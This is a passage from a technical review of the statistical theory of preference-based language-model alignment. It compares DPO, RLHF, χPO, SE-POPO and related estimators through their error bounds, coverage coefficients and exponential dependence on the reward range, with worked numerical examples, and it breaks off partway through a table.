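*Beyond RLHF* argues against using π_β as the target. If β stays fixed, the learned policy stays tied to the reference policy however many comparisons there are. If β goes to zero as comparisons accumulate, the policy collapses onto the responses with the highest reward, which is undesirable in a language model. The paper instead proposes targeting the ideal model π_t, which determines the labels through a Bradley–Terry model with reward γ·log π_t. A larger γ makes preferences more decisive for the same probabilities. Learning from comparisons then means estimating the distribution π_t, for which the paper proposes three estimators.

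Preference maximum likelihood chooses the policy that makes the observed labels most likely, by minimising the average of −log σ(γ·log[π(a⁺|x)/π(a⁻|x)]). This is the DPO loss without the reference policy's probabilities.

Preference distillation first fits a reward model R̂ to the labels. It then trains a policy on the same pairs, using the predicted win probability σ(R̂(x,a⁺) − R̂(x,a⁻)) in place of the human's yes-or-no choice. This probability is a less noisy training label than one sampled from the reward model.

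Reverse-KL minimisation also fits R̂, but then samples responses from the policy and maximises

E_π[R̂(x,a)] + γ·H(π),

where H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. This is the RLHF objective with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. In practice each method also includes a KL penalty towards a starting model, but the theorems set its weight to zero.

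| Estimator | Bound on KL(π_t‖π̂), multiplied by n |
|---|---|
| Preference maximum likelihood | C_Π·log(\|Π\|/δ)/γ² |
| Preference distillation | C_Π·log(\|Π\|/δ)/γ² |
| Reverse-KL minimisation | log(\|Π\|/δ) + C_R·log(\|R\|/δ)/γ² |

The bounds omit constants that depend on B, the bound on the centred log-probabilities. C_Π is the generalised coverage coefficient of Agarwal and colleagues with π_t as the target, so it must hold for every candidate policy. R is the class of reward models, and C_R is the corresponding coefficient for the policies proportional to exp(R̂/γ).

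The 1/n rate comes from the quadratic approximation to the KL divergence. Let v be the error in a response's estimated log-probability, after subtracting its average under the sampling policy. Then

KL(π_t‖π̂) = log E[e^v] − E[v] ≤ E[e^v − 1 − v],

with all averages under π_t. The linear terms cancel, and when v is bounded the right-hand side is at most a constant times E[v²], which the coverage coefficient relates to the error on the data.

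### Why the reverse-KL method pays for coverage only of the reward class

Up to a constant, the reverse-KL objective equals −γ·KL(π‖π̃), where π̃ is proportional to exp(R̂/γ). The paper assumes that the policy class contains every such π̃. Exact optimisation therefore reproduces π̃ on the training prompts, including its probabilities for responses absent from the data. The error on those responses comes only from the reward model, so only C_R multiplies it. The remaining term, log(|Π|/δ)/n, accounts for the error in generalising from n prompts to new ones.

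Distillation uses the same reward model but matches it only on pairs from the sampling policy. Two policies can agree on those pairs and differ elsewhere, so the bound has to include C_Π. If the pairs for distillation come from a stronger starting model with coefficient C₀, the bound improves to order (C₀·log|Π| + C_R·log|R|)/(γ²n).

Suppose there are a million candidate policies and a thousand candidate reward models, with γ = ½, δ = 0.05, C_Π = 100 and C_R = 5. Up to constants, the bound is about 6,700/n for maximum likelihood and 215/n for the reverse-KL method.

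*Beyond RLHF* goes too far in presenting this difference as a theoretical confirmation that RLHF outperforms DPO, because it compares two upper bounds and no lower bound shows that maximum likelihood must do worse. The advantage also depends on a reward class much smaller than the policy class, which the paper justifies with the idea that judging an answer is easier than writing one. In this framework, however, a realisable reward class must represent the log-probabilities of the whole ideal model, including its grammar and style. That makes a small reward class harder to justify here than in RLHF, where the reference policy can supply the fluency.

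### What the labels would have to reveal

*Beyond RLHF* defends its preference model on the grounds that the Bradley–Terry assumption is conventional and that any guarantee about learning the target requires some link between the labels and the target. Stating that link openly is better than taking a reward objective for granted. But this link requires people to prefer a response because the ideal model is more likely to write it, and a better response can be less probable.

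Suppose the ideal model answers a question with one short sentence 10% of the time and with each of 900 longer phrasings 0.1% of the time, so that 90% of its answers are long. The preference model still predicts that the short answer beats any given longer one 99% of the time with γ = 1, and 91% of the time with γ = ½. If annotators find all 901 answers equally good, maximum likelihood converges to a policy that gives each the same probability, and the short answer falls from 10% to about 0.1%.

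Comparisons cannot determine γ either, however many are collected. A learner that assumes γ′ when the true value is γ converges to a policy proportional to π_t^(γ/γ′), which predicts the same labels as π_t does with γ. If π_t = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and γ′ is half the true value, the learner converges to about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). The developer therefore has to choose γ, just as RLHF requires a choice of β.

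Removing the reference policy has a further cost. With a KL penalty of weight β towards π_ref, the reverse-KL solution is proportional to

π_ref^(β/(β+γ))·exp(R̂/(β + γ)).

The exponent on π_ref is less than 1, which flattens the distribution. In the three-response example with β = γ = ½, the solution is about (0.38, 0.33, 0.30), compared with (0.74, 0.20, 0.06) for RLHF with a penalty of weight 1. The paper presents this smoothing as helpful for exploring responses that the starting model seldom gives. For a language model, those responses include vast numbers of meaningless strings. At β = 0, the setting of the theorems, only the estimated reward keeps their probability low. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a typical 100-token string must have a reward about 1,080γ below that of a good answer, or such strings would together be more probable than the answer.

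## Near-zero probabilities and the assumption of bounded log-ratios

DPO scores a response by β times its log-ratio, which has no lower limit. If one policy gives a response probability 10⁻³⁰ and another gives it 10⁻³⁰⁰, in practice neither will produce it, yet its implicit rewards under the two policies differ by about 620β. Training pushes the probabilities of rejected responses toward zero because preference datasets usually contain a given pair of responses only once. The DPO loss for that pair keeps falling as the rejected response becomes less likely, and no finite log-ratio minimises it. Error bounds need a finite reward range, so proofs about DPO-type losses assume that the log-ratios of all candidate policies are bounded.

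### What the assumptions limit

| Work | Limit on every candidate policy π | How the bound depends on the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | The implicit rewards β·φ(π/π_ref) of any two responses differ by at most V_max | Polynomially |
| *Beyond RLHF* | log π(a\|x) is within B of its average under the sampling policy μ | Exponentially |
| Agarwal and colleagues | \|log π(a\|x)\| is at most L | Exponentially for the logistic loss |

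For a language model, B and L have to be very large. In the earlier calculation for 100-token responses, L is at least about 1,080. If a candidate gives responses from μ an average log-probability of −100, B is at least about 980. V_max avoids this problem because it compares π with π_ref, and a meaningless string can be extremely improbable under both policies and still have a ratio close to 1.

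However, the same V_max restricts policies more under χPO than under DPO. Suppose a candidate keeps every token's probability within a factor of e^0.1 of its reference value. The probability ratio of a 100-token response then lies between e^(−10) and e^10. At β = 0.1, DPO's implicit rewards differ by at most 2, while χPO's can differ by about 2,200 because its link function φ(z) = z + log z includes the ratio itself. A bound that is polynomial in V_max is therefore polynomial in the largest probability ratio, so it can grow exponentially with the log-ratio. This is a minor problem for χPO, because its target policy has small ratios and the candidate class can exclude policies with large ones.

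### The curvature of the loss

Agarwal and colleagues need the limit on log-probabilities because, where the loss is flat, policies with very different rewards can have almost the same loss. If the expected loss has curvature c around its minimum, a policy whose loss is within ε of the minimum has a mean squared error of order ε/c in its log-probability differences. The curvature is constant for IPO's squared loss, but for DPO's logistic loss at a log-ratio difference of z, it is β²·σ(βz)·(1 − σ(βz)), which shrinks like exp(−β|z|) as |z| grows.

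A 2025 experiment trained T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts, using either the logistic or the squared loss. Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the summaries with those of the starting model. The summaries improved at a similar rate under both losses at first. With the logistic loss, their quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while with the squared loss it stayed near its best. The table shows the average log-ratio difference at the end of training and the curvature there.

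| Loss | β | Log-ratio difference | Reported curvature | Curvature times β² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.1 | 73 | 0.00066 | 0.0000066 |
| Squared (IPO) | 0.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The reported values match the second derivative with respect to the log-ratio difference multiplied by β. The theorem uses the second derivative with respect to the difference itself, which introduces a factor of β². With that factor, the squared loss is about 76,000 times as curved as the logistic loss, rather than 3,000 times. Even this ratio understates the problem for DPO, because the theorem depends on the largest log-ratio difference, and 73 is an average.

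The squared loss achieves this by fitting something other than Bradley–Terry rewards. If a beats b with probability p, the squared loss is smallest at a log-ratio difference of (2p − 1)/β, which never exceeds 1/β. Suppose three responses have Bradley–Terry rewards 0, 2 and 4. The best log-ratio differences, multiplied by β, are 0.76 between neighbours and 0.96 between the first and the last. The two differences between neighbours must add up to the difference between the first and the last, but their sum is 1.52, so no policy fits all three pairs and the realisability assumption fails. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is the one most at risk, and that the preference model behind the squared loss is less realistic than Bradley–Terry.

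The squared loss is not better in every offline problem. For reinforcement learning from numerical costs, *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a rate of order 1/√n for a pessimistic method with squared loss. Switching to the logarithmic loss improves the rate to 1/n when the comparison policy has a very low expected cost, and the new bound is never worse. The learner in that problem estimates expected costs directly, so it does not have to convert probabilities into log-odds, a step that magnifies estimation errors where the logistic curve is flat.

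### Why over-weighting a response is the expensive mistake

Accurate log-probabilities on average do not guarantee a small KL divergence. Let π_t be the target policy, π̂ the learned one, and r = π̂(a|x)/π_t(a|x). The average of r under π_t is 1, so

KL(π_t‖π̂) = E_{π_t}[−log r] = E_{π_t}[r − 1 − log r].

The expression in the last bracket is never negative. When r is close to 1, it is about ½(log r)², which gives the 1/n rate in *Beyond RLHF*. When r is far from 1, it depends heavily on the direction of the error.

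| r | r − 1 − log r | ½(log r)² |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−10) | 9.0 | 50 |
| e^(−1) | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| e | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| e^10 | 22,015 | 50 |

If π̂ makes a response much too rare, the loss grows only like the logarithm of the ratio, and the squared error overstates it. The loss grows like the ratio itself when π̂ makes a response much too common.

Over-weighted responses contribute at most 1 to the divergence in total, because π_t·r = π̂. A response can have r = e^10 only if its target probability is below e^(−10), so the average under π_t gives it correspondingly little weight. The difficulty is that the divergence can be large even when the squared error is very small.

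For example, suppose the target gives one bad response probability e^(−10), or 0.0045%, and divides the rest equally among 148 good responses. A candidate gives the bad response probability 1/2 and also divides the rest equally among the good ones. Both policies satisfy the assumption with B = 5, and the candidate's log-probability for the bad response is 10 too high relative to the good ones. Under the target, the mean squared error in centred log-probabilities is only 0.0045, yet the KL divergence is 0.69.

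Data from the target would not help much, because the bad response would appear in only about one comparison in 11,000. Until it appears, the labels provide no way to distinguish the candidate from the target. The coverage coefficient in *Beyond RLHF* equals 1 here because the data cover the target perfectly, but they don't cover the learned policy well, and its C^π is about 5,500. The limit B therefore partly substitutes for all-policy coverage, since it restricts how much probability any candidate can move to a response that the target rarely gives.

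The direction of the KL divergence matters less than the bound in *Beyond RLHF* suggests. The paper bounds KL(π̂‖π_t) by KL(π_t‖π̂) times a constant of order e^(8B)/B, which is about 2 billion at B = 2.5. Comparing the two divergences directly avoids the exponential. With s = π_t/π̂, KL(π̂‖π_t) is the average under π̂ of s − 1 − log s, and KL(π_t‖π̂) is the average under π̂ of s·log s − s + 1. The ratio of the first expression to the second is largest when s is smallest. Since s is at least e^(−4B), this ratio is at most about 4B when B is large, and at most 9 at B = 2.5.

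### The constant left out of *Beyond RLHF*

The appendix to *Beyond RLHF* allows us to restore the factors in B that its theorems omit. For preference maximum likelihood, the proof has three steps:

1. Inverting the logistic curve limits the mean squared error in centred log-probabilities under μ to order exp(4γB)/γ² times log(|Π|/δ)/n.
2. The coverage coefficient C_Π converts this into an error under π_t.
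3. The inequality for r − 1 − log r converts the squared error into a KL divergence.

The last step costs a factor of about e^(4B)/(16B²), because r can be as large as e^(4B). The proof also has to allow for errors in the normalising constants of the two policies, which costs about 4B²·e^(4B) more. Together the two factors come to about e^(8B)/4. Up to a numerical constant, the full bound is

KL(π_t‖π̂) ≤ C_Π·exp(8B + 4γB)·log(|Π|/δ)/(γ²n).

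Much of this exponential is avoidable. If v is the error in the centred log-probability, KL(π_t‖π̂) is at most E_{π_t}[e^v − 1 − v], as in the earlier derivation of the 1/n rate. This bound already accounts for the normalising constants. Since v is at most 2B, the divergence is at most (e^(2B) − 1 − 2B)/(4B²) times the mean squared error. This factor is close to the best possible, since at B = 5 it is 220, and the divergence in the example with 148 responses is 153 times the mean squared error.

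The table shows how the factors grow if γB stays at 1.

| B | γ | Logistic factor, exp(4γB)/γ² | Ratio factor, direct argument | Ratio factor, published proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 55 | 1.1 | 700 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 220 | 3.1 | 2.2 million |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1,400 | 220 | 6×10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5,500 | 1.2 million | 1.4×10³⁴ |

With γB fixed, the logistic factor grows only like B², because it equals exp(4γB)·B²/(γB)². The ratio factor doesn't contain γ, so it remains exponential in B. The ratio factor also affects the reverse-KL method, whose bound has a separate term log(|Π|/δ)/n. This term appears to have no constant, but it has a factor of about 2e^(4B) in the published proof.

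The labels determine whether γB is small, so the developer cannot make it small. If B were 980 and γB were 1, a response would have to be about e^980 times as likely as another under the target to win 73% of comparisons. Two sensible answers whose log-probabilities differ by 20 would split the votes 50.5% to 49.5%. Real annotators are more decisive than that. Using a smaller γ in the loss leaves the labels unchanged and makes the learned distribution more peaked, so B rises in proportion and the ratio factor gets worse. A larger γ lowers B, but the learned distribution is then flatter than the ideal model's.

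Changing the loss does not remove the ratio factor either, because the conversion from log-probabilities to KL divergence comes after the step that uses the loss. Agarwal and colleagues use a similar exponential inequality for the normalising constants, so better curvature addresses only the logistic factor.

### Remedies and their costs

χPO clips the predicted reward differences in its loss. With R_max = 1, the limit is 2, which corresponds to a win rate of 88%. Once a predicted difference reaches the limit, making the rejected response rarer no longer lowers the loss. The developer has to know R_max, since a limit of 2 would treat a true difference of 5 as 2. Clipping also acts only on responses in the dataset, so it cannot stop a policy from giving half its probability to a response that annotators never saw. Huang and colleagues therefore still need V_max in their theorem.

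Filtering removes policies from the candidate class if the implicit rewards of any two responses differ by more than 2R_max. For χPO, this would make V_max equal to 2R_max without weakening its statistical guarantee, because the filter keeps χPO's target policy. But exact filtering would require checking all possible responses to every prompt, and Huang and colleagues concede that it may be hard in practice. Filtering helps DPO less, because a filter that keeps the KL-optimal policy also keeps other policies with equally large ratios on the wrong responses.

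A developer can instead start with reward functions whose outputs lie between 0 and R_max and define one candidate policy from each. Huang and colleagues show that the limit on implicit rewards then holds automatically. However, the normalising constant that cancels in DPO does not cancel here, so the developer needs reinforcement learning or some other approximation to obtain a policy that can generate text.

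The χ² link suits the asymmetry of the KL divergence because it limits ratios that are too high, the more serious mistake, while still allowing ratios that are too low. χPO's penalty keeps the optimal policy's ratios to π_ref below 1 + R_max/β, but lets them fall to about exp(−R_max/β). The drawback is that the policy moves slowly towards good responses that are rare under π_ref. Suppose the best response has reference probability one in a million and a reward 1 higher than all others. With the KL penalty, the optimal policy can give this response half the time at β = 0.07, whereas χPO needs β of about 0.000002 to reach the same frequency.

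Explicit KL terms penalise a policy for moving probability to responses that are rare under π_ref, including responses outside the dataset. *Beyond RLHF* adds such a term to maximum likelihood in its experiments. Estimating the term requires sampling from the model during training, which raised the training time from about three hours for DPO to six on the same four GPUs. As with HyPO, the term does not limit the ratio of the policy's probability to π_ref's for a single rare response.

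### Bounded relative density ratios

A method from 2026 chooses a target whose ratio to the reference policy is bounded by definition. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, use responses that annotators have labelled individually as preferred or non-preferred. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the distributions of these two groups. The method assumes that

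π_ref = α·p⁺ + (1 − α)·p⁻

for some α between 0 and 1, and it takes p⁺ as the target. The ratio p⁺/π_ref can then never exceed 1/α. Training fits π/π_ref to this ratio by a form of logistic regression, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. Once a preferred response becomes 1/α times as likely as under π_ref, its term in the loss no longer favours raising its probability.

An earlier method, direct density ratio optimisation, instead fits the ratio p⁻/p⁺, which has no upper limit. Its error bound contains 1/m₊², where m₊ is the smallest positive probability of any response under p⁺. If one response has probability e^(−100), this factor is at least e^200. The bound of Takahashi and colleagues has factors of 1/α in its place. In their experiments with Llama 3 8B, the new method won 17.3% of comparisons against a GPT-4 Turbo baseline after training on one dataset, and the earlier method won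 15.7%. On a second dataset, the two performed about equally.

The ratio is bounded because the chosen target departs only modestly from the reference. With α = 0.39, the value for the first dataset, a response with a reference probability of one in a million can have a target probability of at most 2.6 in a million. The assumption also requires the share of preferred responses to be the same for every prompt, which Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge may not hold in their data.

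The guarantee limits the average of (π̂ − p⁺)² under p⁺, so it is weaker than the comparison of constants suggests. Near-zero probabilities no longer make the bound large, but differences between such small probabilities barely affect this error. If neither policy gives any response a probability above one in a million, the error is at most 10⁻¹², even if the two policies have no responses in common.

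The theorem also limits the candidates' ratios indirectly, through two conditions on a function f. The second derivative of f must stay above some μ > 0, and the first derivative must have a finite Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast it can change. For the logistic version used in training, f″(t) = 1/(t(1 + t)), which approaches zero as the ratio t grows and infinity as t approaches zero. Both conditions therefore hold only if every candidate's ratio to π_ref is bounded above and away from zero. The mixture assumption bounds the target's ratio but not the candidates'.

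### What an assumption on the reference policy would have to exclude

*Beyond RLHF* suggests that stronger assumptions about the starting model could reduce the exponential dependence on B, but leaves the details to future work. Such an assumption would first have to exclude reference policies whose responses reveal little about the target. Kim and colleagues use such a policy in their lower bound. They combine a set of nearly uniform target policies with an adversarial reference policy, chosen so that identifying the correct target takes as many comparisons as the worst-case coverage allows. If the responses came from another model, that model's coverage would determine the number of comparisons instead.

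Assuming that the reference policy is close to the target on average would not be enough. In the example with 148 responses, even if the reference policy equalled the target, maximum likelihood could still choose the candidate that gives the bad response half the time. The analysed objective contains no reference policy, so a good one improves only the selection of responses to compare.

The assumption would therefore have to restrict the candidates as well. It could require the target and every candidate to give each response a probability within a factor of e^D of its reference probability. Centred log-probability errors are then at most 4D, and the ratio factor is at most of order e^(4D)/D². This factor is about 3 at D = 1, whatever the vocabulary size. But this would mean assuming that the reference policy is already nearly right about every response, since D = 1 lets no response become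 more than 2.7 times as likely. The logistic factor would remain, because two responses from a good reference policy can still have very different probabilities under the target.

Without any limit on log-probabilities, plain maximum likelihood cannot have a uniform guarantee of this kind. For any number of comparisons, the bad response in the example can be so rare that the data almost certainly never include it. A candidate that gives this response half the time then fits the labels as well as the target does. The lower limit on probabilities is easier to relax. When π̂ makes a response rarer than the target does, r − 1 − log r is at most ½(log r)², however small r is. Converting squared errors into a KL divergence therefore requires only an upper limit on π̂/π_t, but inverting the logistic curve still requires a limit on the reward differences between sampled responses.

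## Whether the exponential in the reward range can be removed

The offline guarantees for Bradley–Terry labels described so far all either contain a factor exponential in the reward range or omit it by treating it as a constant. Huang and colleagues call this dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that Xie and colleagues (2024) conjectured it might be unavoidable even online, where annotators label new responses during training. Chen and colleagues refute that conjecture with an online algorithm, SE-POPO, whose sample complexity grows polynomially with R_max. SE-POPO chooses which responses annotators compare, which an offline learner cannot do.

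### Better comparison partners

Suppose a learner wants to know how far a response y falls short of the best response y\*, and annotators compare each of them with a partner y′. Inverting the logistic curve divides a small error in the win probability of y by the curve's slope, σ′(r(y) − r(y′)). This magnifies the error by a factor of order exp(R_max) only when the reward gap between y and y′ is as large as the reward range.

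For example, let y\* have reward 9 and y have reward 8. Both beat a response with reward 0 almost every time, but against a response with reward 8, y\* wins 73% of comparisons and y wins 50%. Several online methods draw one response from the current policy and the other from π_ref. Chen and colleagues argue that these methods stop learning once the policy is much better than π_ref, because the policy's responses then win almost every comparison whether or not they are the best available.

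Their main lemma makes the benefit of a good partner precise. If r(y) − r(y′) is at most 1, then

r(y\*) − r(y) ≤ 20·R_max·[P(y\* ≻ y′) − P(y ≻ y′)].

The proof has three cases. Since y is at most 1 better than its partner, it wins at most 73% of the time. If y\* wins at least 80%, the two win probabilities differ by at least 0.05, and the loss in reward cannot exceed R_max. The same holds if y wins less than 45%, because y\* always wins at least half. In the remaining case, both responses are within 1.5 of the partner's reward, where the slope of the logistic curve is at least 0.149. The lemma needs no lower limit on the reward of y, so it only excludes partners that are too weak.

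### How SE-POPO finds good partners

At the start, the learner's only partner is π_ref, which may be almost R_max worse than the best policy. SE-POPO therefore improves the partner in stages. Each stage fixes a partner policy and runs a subroutine called POPO for T rounds. In each round, POPO draws one response from the current policy and one from the partner, obtains a label, and refits the policy to all the labels from that stage. The policy POPO returns becomes the partner in the next stage, and the policy from the last stage is the final output.

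POPO maximises the DPO log-likelihood plus α times the candidate policy's win rate against the partner, as predicted by the policy's own implicit reward. The second term encourages exploration because, among policies that fit the labels about equally well, it favours those with a higher predicted win rate. Earlier online methods also added a bonus for optimism, but they used the highest regularised reward that a candidate reward function allows. A bonus based on win rates cannot exceed α, so an implausibly large reward estimate adds little to it.

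Over T rounds, the average shortfall of POPO's win rate against the partner, compared with the win rate of the optimal policy, is at most of order

√(d·log(N/δ)/T) + β·KL(π\*‖π_ref),

up to a logarithmic factor. Here N is the number of candidate reward functions, π\* is the policy with the highest expected reward, and d measures the complexity of the win probabilities. This bound contains no exponential because it never converts win rates into rewards.

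A high win rate guarantees a higher reward than the partner's, even when the partner is weak. If the best response beats the partner 99.99% of the time and POPO finds a response whose win rate is within 10 percentage points of that, the new response wins about 90% of comparisons. By the Bradley–Terry formula, its reward is then at least 2.2 higher than the partner's. Chen and colleagues count on a gain of only 1 per stage, so they use about R_max stages. By the last stage, the partner's reward is usually within 1 of the best response's, so the lemma applies.

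The full theorem states that SE-POPO finds a policy with regret at most ε using order

d·R_max⁷·log(N/δ)/ε²

comparisons, again up to logarithmic factors, if β is small enough. The seventh power comes from adding up worst cases. In each stage, a share of responses proportional to R_max/√T may fail to improve. After R_max stages, that share can be proportional to R_max²/√T, and each of these responses can cost up to R_max in reward. Keeping a total loss of R_max³/√T below ε requires T of order R_max⁶/ε², and there are R_max stages.

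Removing the exponential matters more in principle than for typical reward ranges. R_max⁷ is larger than exp(2R_max) when R_max is between about 1.6 and 6.6, and a response whose reward is 6.6 higher than another's already wins 99.86% of comparisons. R_max⁷ also exceeds exp(R_max), which is closer to the number of comparisons actually needed to measure a large gap, until R_max reaches about 21.

The factor d can also be large. Chen and colleagues assume that win probabilities are linear in d known features. If rewards are linear in a few features, win probabilities generally are not, because the logistic function is nonlinear. Representing the win probabilities exactly can then take as many features as there are distinct pairs. An appendix replaces d with a more general measure of complexity, but whether that measure stays small for a large reward range depends on the reward class. With one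 prompt and one fixed partner, the win rates form a table with one entry per response, so d need not exceed the number of responses and the refutation still holds.

The language model experiments do not test the dependence on R_max. In 2025, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds, using a reward model instead of human annotators. On held-out prompts from the training distribution, the win rates were 73.3% for SE-POPO, 73.0% for XPO (the method of Xie and colleagues) and 72.4% for iterative DPO. All three methods drew both responses from the current policy, so they differed only in the bonus.

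A separate test did vary the partner, the model that supplies the second response in each training pair. After two rounds of iterative DPO, the trained model won about 87% of comparisons with the initial model with either partner, but its average reward was −3.35 with the current model as partner and −4.09 with the initial one. This fits the argument, since a win rate against a weak opponent barely rises as the model improves further. For the third round, the table shows a much higher average reward with the initial model as partner, which contradicts both the paper's text and its main results. The paper has probably swapped two entries.

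### What a fixed set of pairs allows

Offline, the learner can't choose which responses to compare, but the dataset may contain useful pairs by chance. Suppose a prompt has two good responses, a with reward 9 and b with reward 8, and a bad response c with reward 0. The sampling policy gives a and b probability 0.01 each and c probability 0.98. How many random pairs does a learner need to tell that a is better than b?

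One comparison provides σ′(g) units of information about a reward gap g, and the variance of the estimated gap is one over the total information. We consider the number of pairs at which the standard error of the estimated gap between a and b equals the true gap, which is 1.

- Direct comparisons of a and b make up 0.02% of random pairs, and each provides 0.197 units. About 25,000 pairs are enough, of which five are direct comparisons.
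- Comparisons with c make up nearly 4% of pairs, but each provides only 0.00012 units for a and 0.00034 for b. Using these alone, the learner needs about 566,000 pairs.

This illustration uses a modest standard of proof. Requiring two standard errors would multiply both figures by four. In the table, the probability of each good response and the lead of a over c vary, while b stays 1 below a.

| Probability of a and of b | Lead of a over c | Pairs needed, using a–b comparisons only | Using comparisons with c only | Using both |
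|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 25,000 | 11,000 | 7,500 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 25,000 | 566,000 | 24,000 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 25,000 | 228 million | 25,000 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 2.5 million | 5.6 million | 1.7 million |

The number of pairs needed at first grows exponentially with the lead, then levels off once direct comparisons of a and b require fewer pairs than comparisons with c. That level depends on coverage. If a and b each have probability p, the policy that always gives a has C^π = 1/p. Direct comparisons make up a fraction 2p² of the pairs, so relying on them takes a number of pairs proportional to (C^π)², while relying on comparisons with c takes a number proportional to C^π·exp(R_max).

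The same example gives a lower bound for every offline method, including pessimistic ones. Suppose a second case exchanges the rewards of a and b, and the learner knows that one of the two cases is true. Whatever policy it returns, its regrets in the two cases add up to at least 1. The labels of n random pairs distinguish the cases only through their KL divergence, which is n times 0.000097 when the rewards are 9, 8 and 0. By a standard inequality of Bretagnolle and Huber, the expected regret in at least one case is therefore no less than

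¼·exp(−n/10,400).

Expected regret below 0.05 in both cases requires at least 17,000 pairs, which is close to the estimate of 25,000.

The exponential in this bound describes how fast the chance of a mistake falls with n. Such rates are called instance-dependent because they use the actual gap between the best and second-best responses. A worst-case bound allows the gap to shrink. If the rewards of a and b differ by ε instead of 1, the same argument shows that regret well below ε requires at least order

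min{C², C·exp(R_max)}/ε²

comparisons, where C is the coverage coefficient of the policy that always gives the best response.

This result partly supports Huang and colleagues. It implies that a worst-case offline guarantee proportional to C must contain a factor of at least order exp(R_max). When C equals exp(R_max), the lower bound is exp(2R_max)/ε², which exceeds C/ε² times any polynomial in R_max once R_max is large enough. A factor of order exp(R_max) is also sufficient, because inverting the Hellinger distance directly and applying the χ² penalty to a bounded reward model gives a bound of order C·exp(R_max)·log(N/δ)/ε².

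The lower bound leaves open whether a guarantee proportional to C² could avoid the exponential.

### Refined bounds for the logistic model

The calculation with information units has a rigorous counterpart. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, restate a confidence bound by Jun and colleagues (2021) for rewards that are linear in d features. For any fixed difference of features z, the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate is at most

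2.4·√(zᵀH⁻¹z)·√(log(2(2 + t)/δ)),

where t is the number of distinct feature differences in the data. The Fisher information matrix H adds up σ′(g)·zzᵀ over the comparisons, with g the true reward gap of each. The bound requires that the choice of pairs does not depend on the labels, and a fixed dataset of random pairs meets this requirement.

Unlike the standard bounds, this one weights each comparison by how informative it is. With d = 2 and δ = 0.05, it limits the error in the gap between a and b to 1 after about 740,000 pairs. But the theorem applies only once every compared gap, including the gap of 9 between a and c, is estimated with a variance below about 1/520, which takes about 65 million pairs. The exponential is therefore absent from the main term but remains in the condition. In this example, the condition looks like an artefact of the proof, because ranking a above b does not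 require knowing exactly how bad c is.

Zhao and Jun use the bound for active learning, where an algorithm chooses which of the available pairs to label in order to predict the winner of every available pair. A gap can be estimated less precisely when it is far from zero, so their main term divides the variance of each gap by the gap squared. The initial phase of their algorithm still takes a number of labels proportional to one over the smallest slope among the available pairs, a factor of about 8,100 for a gap of 9.

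The lower bound matches the main term only up to a factor that also grows exponentially with the largest gap. For a single pair with a gap of 9, the main term is about 100, up to logarithmic factors, but a few labels are enough to show which response is better, because the better one wins almost every time. The main term is too large because the proof uses the slope at the true gap, where the curve is nearly flat, although the learner only has to rule out a gap of zero or less.

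Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, do study fixed datasets. Their measure of success is the share of test pairs that the learned reward orders correctly. With high probability, this share is at least

P(gap ≥ k) − D·(complexity term)/(k²·λ)

for every k > 0. The first term is the share of test pairs whose true reward gap is at least k. The second allows for estimation error, which shrinks as n grows. The connectivity λ compares how much two candidate reward functions differ on the compared pairs with how much they differ on the test distribution, and takes the worst case over candidates.

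Large gaps help in this bound because a moderate error cannot reverse them. However, connectivity counts every comparison equally, even when the outcome is predictable. In the three-response example with a uniform test distribution, λ is about 1.5, compared with 3 if all three pairs were equally common. Judged by λ, the lack of direct comparisons between a and b hardly matters, since c connects them. Comparisons with a much worse response are less informative, but this affects only the constants, which depend on an assumed limit on the scores. Weighting each comparison by σ′(g) would make the connectivity account for this.

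In simulations with 16 responses, Pukdee and colleagues varied the rejected responses from mostly bad to mostly good. Both extremes reduced connectivity, and low connectivity went with poor accuracy. Close comparisons between the best responses are therefore not enough to rank all the responses. Ranking the bad ones matters less if the goal is only to learn a good policy.

Their work also shows that the reward range is hard to judge from a trained model. They trained linear reward models on frozen embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. The average learned reward gaps ranged from 8.8 to 11.3. If those were true Bradley–Terry gaps, exp(R_max) would be at least in the thousands. But the models ordered only 74% to 82% of the test pairs correctly, so gaps of that size mostly reflect overconfidence, and a developer cannot infer R_max from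 them.

### Learning win rates without rewards

Another approach avoids estimating rewards. A general preference model allows any win probabilities that satisfy P(a ≻ b|x) + P(b ≻ a|x) = 1, so it permits cycles, which the Bradley–Terry model excludes. With cycles, there may be no best response, so the usual target is the minimax winner, the policy with the highest win rate against its strongest opponent. If the learner may mix policies freely, the minimax winner wins at least half the time against every other policy.

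Write ℓ(π, π′) for the win rate of π against π′ minus its loss rate. The error of a learned policy π̂ is its duality gap,

DG(π̂) = max_π ℓ(π, π̂) − min_π ℓ(π̂, π),

which equals twice the largest margin by which any policy beats π̂. The learner can estimate ℓ directly by least squares. Since it never has to convert a win probability into a reward, it never inverts the logistic curve, and the exponential does not arise.

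The drawback, as Huang and colleagues prove, is that single-policy coverage is no longer enough. There are two problems that differ only in their true preferences, and in both the data cover a minimax winner with a worst-case coefficient of at most 2. Every algorithm has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 on one of these problems, however many comparisons it receives and even if it knows that one of the two preference models is correct.

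For example, suppose there are three possible responses, a, b and c. The data contain only a and b, in equal shares, and annotators prefer each of them half the time.

| Win rate | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 50% | 50% |
| a against c | 70% | 0% |
| b against c | 0% | 70% |

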